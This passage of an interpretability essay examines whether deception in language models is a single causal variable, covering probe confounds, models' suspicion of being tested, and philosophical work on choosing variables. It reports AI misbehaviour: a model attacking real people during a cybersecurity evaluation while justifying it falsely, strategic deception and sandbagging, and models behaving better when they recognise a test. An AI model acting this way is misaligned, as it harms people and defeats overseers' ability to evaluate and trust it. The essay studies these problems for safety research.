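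- The model may be role-playing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the president, it included stage directions about its own posture. Asked who would probably write such prompts, it often answered that they came from an AI safety researcher.
- The prompt may change the model's beliefs. Told that it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini was very hard to talk out of the claim. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, it nearly always dropped its role when told to stop role-playing.

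Poor labels can make a single variable look like several. Suppose a probe detects strategic deception perfectly, but 30 per cent of the replies labelled deceptive are role-play, which it scores like honest replies. The probe then ranks 70 per cent of the replies labelled deceptive above the honest ones and ranks the rest at chance, so its AUROC is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Another dataset with more role-play would give a lower score, even if the probe detected strategic deception perfectly in both.

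One reply is to detect known falsehoods instead, as Liars' Bench does, since most serious deception involves saying something the model believes is false. This avoids judging the model's intentions, but researchers still have to establish what it believes in that context. Another is to use the model's written reasoning as the label, which is usually clear when a model states a plan to deceive. However, a probe tested only on such cases might detect the written plan rather than the deception. Written reasoning may also become less useful, as *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening.

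A third reply is that probes trained on simple cases may still generalise to strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept that they might, but point out that nobody can check without some reliable examples of such deception.

### Suspicion of being tested

Most examples of deception come from artificial scenarios, and models often detect that the scenarios are artificial. Detecting this can act as a common cause, just as air pressure affects both a barometer's reading and the weather. This detection changes the activations that a probe reads and may also change whether the model deceives.

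If 90 per cent of the deceptive examples and 10 per cent of the honest ones look like tests to the model, a probe that detects only suspicion of being tested has an AUROC of 0.9. Among pairs of one deceptive and one honest example, it ranks 81 per cent correctly and ties on 18 per cent. It would be useless against a model that deceived people without suspecting a test. Smith and colleagues found that all but one of the models they asked considered most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real applications, so this kind of imbalance is a real possibility when a dataset takes its lies and honest replies from different sources.

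Researchers can't remove this confounding by observation alone if a model suspects a test in almost every run. If it did so in 95 of 100 runs, only five runs without suspicion would be left for comparison, too few to separate the effect of suspicion from that of the scenario. Researchers would then have to change the model's suspicion themselves, for example by making the scenario more realistic.

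Anthropic has measured how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested seems to affect what it does. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's audits, and a judge scored the evidence that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts for the recent Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic published little or no estimate of the size or direction of suspicion's effect on the model's behaviour, which is needed to correct for confounding.

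A model's stated suspicion that it is being tested may also not drive its behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity evaluation. In simulated repetitions, it frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The variable "the model suspects a test" may therefore cover both a belief that guides the model's actions and a justification it writes for them, and an experiment that changes one may leave the other unchanged.

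### Reading, changing and sharing a variable

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses refusal to show how claims can go beyond their evidence. If a layer's activations predict refusal, we may conclude that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing the activations changes refusal, we may conclude that they affect it under the conditions tested, but not that we have found the model's refusal mechanism. It is a still stronger claim that one variable both predicts and affects refusal in every context.

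| Claim | Refusal | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Activations reveal it | Yes, in English and several other languages | Yes within most datasets, unreliably across them |
| Changing activations changes it | Yes, in several families of models | Limited evidence |
| One variable does both across contexts | Unsettled | Not shown, and transfer failures count against it |

The evidence for deception as a variable is limited. In one small test, Al Zami and colleagues found that steering a model with a persona direction made it less likely to disclose a hidden fact. But in Llama, the persona directions failed to separate lies from honest denials with the same wording, so a direction that affects concealment doesn't necessarily detect lies about knowledge. Parasite features also show that combining a direction that predicts something with another that changes it doesn't produce one real variable.

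### One variable, several or none

If deception is one variable, a direction learned from one kind of deception should detect the others, and changing it should reduce lies, misleading omissions and sandbagging. Both results should hold when the wording and the model's suspicion are held constant, and the direction should stay inactive when the model writes fiction. Trained probes meet a few of these conditions in some datasets, but none has met them all.

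If deception is a family of narrower variables, researchers should be able to set them separately. One intervention might reduce concealment without affecting lies, and another might do the reverse. The variables might also be components, such as the information the model has and the belief its output is aimed at producing in the audience, which combine to produce different kinds of deception. The knowledge direction and the differences between specialised probes fit this option best, although mislabelled examples could produce some of the same differences.

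Deception might also be a category of behaviour with no internal counterpart. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect them, but each may come from a separate search, with no part of the program representing discovered attacks. Researchers would have evidence for this option if probes kept failing to transfer on well-labelled examples, and if interventions that stopped one deceptive reply had no consistent effect on similar ones. They could still explain individual cases causally, but a monitor would have to rely on behaviour or case-by-case investigation.

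The several directions that affect refusal may feed into one later variable. Researchers could test this by removing each early direction in turn while holding a candidate variable in a later layer at its original value. If the model still refused every time, the early directions would be separate causes that act through a single refusal variable. If some removals stopped the refusal, at least one other route would affect refusal, and one variable would not be enough.

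## Whether the right variables depend on the investigator's aims

A developer who wants a language model to stop refusing harmless requests needs a variable that changes refusal with few side effects. A researcher who wants to explain a refusal also has to know whether several early directions act through one later variable. The two may reasonably choose different variables for the same network, which raises the worry that causation itself depends on what we want. Three claims are easily confused here:

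- Our interests determine which questions we ask.
- Our interests determine which variables are best for answering a given question.
- Our interests determine whether X causes Y.

Hardly anyone disputes that the right variables depend on the question being asked. In one of Woodward's examples, one researcher studies the molecules that open and close a neuron's ion channels, while another studies the circuit structure that lets the whole neuron fire. They are investigating different things, so their causal claims don't conflict.

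### Woodward on fixed aims

Woodward justifies his criteria for choosing variables by the aims they serve. A referee worried that this makes causal truth depend on the investigator's goals. Woodward replied that he meant broad goals, such as causal explanation or prediction, not personal preferences, such as some psychologists' liking for purely behavioural variables. Once we adopt causal explanation as the aim and say what it requires, the system determines which variables achieve it.

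His argument applies to the barometer. Suppose one person only wants to forecast storms and uses barometer readings, while another wants to know what would prevent a storm and uses air pressure. The forecasts may be excellent, but they would be false if we read them as claims about what happens when somebody moves the needle. The forecaster isn't making causal claims, so no causal claim is true for one of them and false for the other.

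Woodward also answers the charge that preferring variables people can manipulate is anthropocentric. We can measure and set the pressure of a gas because pressure is stable on the scales at which we operate, and the physics of gases explains why pressure is stable on those scales while other quantities we might define are not.

This argument defends objective causal facts well, but it is less convincing about the choice of variables. One researcher may want a relationship that holds in many populations, while another wants accurate answers about a single patient. Both want causal explanations, but they may differ over how much ambiguity to accept to get a variable that is easy to measure. If we count all such preferences as part of the aim, the system does determine the best variables, but only because the aim already includes our interests.

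### Prediction, control and populations

Danks (2015), in *Goal-dependence in (scientific) ontology*, argues that two theories of the same domain can each be best for some reasonable scientific goal but posit incompatible objects. In one of his cases, the goal is to predict a quantity T, either from observations or after an intervention. In simulations by Fancsali, these two goals required incompatible sets of variables, whichever aspect of T one wanted to predict. His other case, from climate science, is about how to divide the ocean into regions.

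In the example of the images of bars, vertical bars are worth recording for someone who wants to predict the neuron's behaviour, but not for someone who wants to control it. This supports the claim that the best variables depend on our aims. It doesn't support the claim that causal facts do, because both people can agree that vertical bars have no effect on the neuron. Their lists of variables conflict only if each is meant to be a complete list of what exists.

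Combining all the goals into a single weighted standard would avoid this pluralism. Danks leaves this possibility open, but knows of no concrete proposal and doubts that anyone could justify a particular set of weights.

In *Encoding Causal Macrovariables*, Höltgen (2021) presents a method that lets the investigator choose how detailed the variables are. A neural network compresses one dataset into a few variables that help to predict another, and a parameter sets how much detail the network discards. Höltgen sees the lack of a single correct setting as an advantage, because different goals call for different levels of detail, but denies that all models are equally good.

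Dong calls variable choice "a highly pragmatic issue". On this view, researchers should ask whether to use X as a cause in a certain kind of study, rather than whether X is a cause. Suppose a drug raises blood pressure by 10 points in half the population and lowers it by 10 in the other half. The average effect is zero, and Dong points out that a causal graph of the whole population may mislead whether or not it has an arrow from the drug to blood pressure. Zero is the right answer for someone forecasting the national average, but a doctor who can tell the two groups apart needs a variable for the group. They can use different variables and still agree on what the drug does to each patient.

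### Causal feature learning with utilities

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, make the investigator's aims part of the definition of a macro-variable. They argue that ordinary causal feature learning separates some states that we should merge. In their invented example, making somebody smoke Marlboros gives a 69.8 per cent chance of death between the ages of 70 and 89, and making them smoke another brand gives 70.2 per cent. Because these probabilities differ, causal feature learning treats the brands as different causes. It also merges states that they think we should keep apart. In the same example, it merges death before 50 with death after 90 because the two are equally probable whatever the person smokes.

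Their alternative starts with the expected utility of setting the cause to a value *c*:

EU(*c*) = Σₑ P(*e* | do(*c*)) *u*(*c*, *e*)

Here *u*(*c*, *e*) is how much the agent values the combination of cause *c* and effect *e*. Two values of the cause belong together if both or neither maximize expected utility. Two values of the effect belong together if the agent values them equally whatever the cause. For the agent in the example, not smoking has an expected utility of about 1,947, while the two brands have about 1,772 and 1,729, so the brands merge into "smoking". Early and late deaths stay separate because the agent values them differently.

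Two people can need different partitions of the same cause. For example, a hay fever tablet might come in three doses. Someone staying at home values relief at 10 and drowsiness at 0, while a driver values relief at 10 and drowsiness at −20.

| Dose | Probability of relief | Probability of drowsiness | Expected utility at home | Expected utility for the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 3 |
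| Medium | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 6 |
| High | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8 | −2 |

The person at home can merge the medium and high doses, since they are tied for best. The driver has to separate those two but can merge the low and high doses, since the driver should avoid both. Ordinary causal feature learning would keep all three doses separate. Each person's partition keeps every distinction that person needs to choose a dose, so neither is making a mistake.

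But both people rely on the same probabilities. The person at home would be wrong to say that the high dose causes no more drowsiness than the medium one, even if the difference mattered little to them. The differences exist whatever a person's interests are, and those interests determine only which ones are worth recording.

The driver's partition is also useful only for this decision. If the pharmacy runs out of medium tablets, the driver needs to know that the low dose is better than nothing and the high dose is worse, but the partition has merged them. This merging also makes "a dose to avoid" a poor variable for explaining relief. Setting the dose to this value is an ambiguous manipulation, because the probability of relief is 0.5 with the low dose and 0.8 with the high one.

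Kinney and Watson also reanalysed the maps of Pacific winds and sea temperatures for an imaginary agent with a strong preference for temperatures near 26°C. The only distinct wind pattern they found was an extreme version of the westerly pattern associated with El Niño. They concluded that this agent distinguishes two main classes of wind, whereas the original method had found four.

One could object that such a method discovers nothing about the climate and merely repeats what the agent cares about. Kinney and Watson reply that scientific discovery is always directed at some goal. For causes, one can also answer that the driver's utilities don't include the probability of drowsiness at each dose. Somebody had to learn that probability from the world, and a different one could have changed the partition. The objection is harder to answer for effects. Whether two effects merge depends only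 on the agent's utilities, so no discovery about the system could change the result.

### Causation relative to a set of variables

None of these arguments implies that causal facts depend on the investigator's interests. The philosopher Veli-Pekka Parkkinen comes closer to that conclusion by defending the view that one thing causes another only relative to a set of variables.

Woodward originally defined causation relative to a set of variables, and the philosopher Michael Strevens objected that this made causation depend on how we represent the world. Woodward then clarified that X is a cause of Y if there is at least one set of variables, known or unknown, relative to which X counts as a cause. Only *direct* causation remains relative to the chosen variables, as with the gas grill's knob and flame.

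Parkkinen thinks this clarification was a mistake, and argues from cases in which two effects cancel. For example, let

- R = 2P
- Q = 3R − 6P

Raising P by 1 raises R by 2. This adds 6 to Q, but P's direct effect subtracts 6, so Q stays the same. Anyone who considers only P and Q will find that no intervention on P changes Q. But raising P by 1 while holding R fixed lowers Q by 6. On Woodward's clarified definition, P is therefore a cause of Q, whichever variables we consider.

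Parkkinen objects that we could then correctly believe that P causes Q without having heard of R, and so without knowing how to change Q. This would break the link between causation and manipulation that interventionism is supposed to provide. Parkkinen would instead say that P causes Q relative to the set {P, Q, R} but not relative to {P, Q}. Such cancellation also occurs in ordinary cases. Exercise heats the body directly but also cools it by making us sweat, and many systems that evolved or were engineered to keep some quantity steady work similarly.

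Parkkinen also argues that an intervention has to come from outside the system it acts on. The investigator therefore has to decide where the system ends, and that decision depends partly on their interests and background knowledge. If a model included everything in the universe, nothing outside it could intervene, and it would be unclear what causal claims about the whole meant.

However, the facts in the example don't depend on anyone's interests. Changing P alone leaves Q unchanged, and changing P while holding R fixed changes Q. Parkkinen accepts this and describes the view as a kind of perspectivism rather than relativism, because once we have drawn the boundary, the facts about manipulation inside it are objective. Our interests affect the verdict only through the choice of variables. Stating the set of variables removes the apparent conflict between "P causes Q" and "P does not cause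 Q", just as stating the city does for "it is noon" and "it is midnight".

A defender of Woodward can also reply that a true claim may be useful even if it is incomplete. If we know that P affects Q by some route, we have a reason to look for R. The remaining dispute is mostly about how to use the word "cause", since both sides predict the same result for every intervention.

### What an interpreter can do to a model

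*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* makes a related claim about language models. It borrows the idea of an affordance from psychology and argues that what we can discover about a model depends on the interactions available to us. The causal facts themselves don't depend on those interactions. In the paper's example, one of two iron filings is magnetised even before anyone brings a magnet to tell them apart.

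The paper also suggests that some tasks need variables to be identified more precisely than others do. Any invertible linear mixture of the true factors is good enough for classifying texts with a linear rule, because if a line separates two groups before the mixing, some line also separates them afterwards. Steering may need only the subspace that a family of related concepts shares, while editing a piece of knowledge requires the individual factors. The purpose therefore determines how much precision we need, but whether a given set of variables has that precision doesn't depend on the purpose.

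*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* (2026), an essay by an interpretability researcher, goes further, arguing that causal inference presupposes well-defined variables and cannot validate them. It also argues that technical restrictions, such as allowing only linear alignment maps, just move the subjective choice elsewhere. For instance, "helpfulness" and "helpfulness that doesn't increase the provider's liability" are different variables. It recommends defining each variable in ordinary language, having people check samples by hand, and publishing the labelling procedure along with the code.

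This is good advice for variables that are meant to match human concepts. But the essay also holds that the choice of an intervention is arbitrary until we tie it to human judgements. This overlooks tests that don't depend on what the labels mean. In the standard example, total cholesterol has no definite effect on heart disease, whatever anyone thinks of the concept. The supposed carry variable in Llama could be made to add 3 as well as 10, which counts against it under any definition of "carry".

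### Judging methods by tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) propose judging research by proxy tasks, measurable tasks that track progress towards a more distant goal, such as making advanced AI safe.

Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers didn't need a complete list of the model's variables to do this.

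Sparse autoencoders did less well by this standard. The DeepMind team had expected a classifier built from a few latents to work better than others on unfamiliar kinds of data, but it mostly did not. They still consider the autoencoders useful for discovering unexpected things in a model, but gave them a lower priority. They say they could not have confidently reached this conclusion from reconstruction error and sparsity, the measures they had been using.

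One objection is that success on a task may not carry over to new cases. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that a proxy task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports the pragmatic approach, adds that the more researchers optimise for a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from the goal.

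Nanda and colleagues accept that a proxy task can diverge from the goal it stands for. In their example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. They recommend continuing to look for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge, testing on different kinds of data, and replacing a proxy that no longer tracks the goal. They also point out that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for example by asking researchers to predict the effect of an intervention or to find a goal that others have hidden in a model. The pragmatist can add that a test on unfamiliar data exposed the weakness of the classifiers built from latents.

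This answer works best when the team can test the new cases. But the team ultimately cares about future models, which nobody can test yet, so they have to assume that whatever made a method work on today's models will still be there. To judge that assumption, they need to know why the method worked, which means asking again which variable they changed.

The same question arises for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the direction that researchers subtracted represented only awareness of being tested, the 8 per cent is evidence of how the model behaves without that awareness. If it also contained something related to misalignment, subtracting the direction might have caused the bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility and don't believe it happened here, but they consider it an important confounder to check for.
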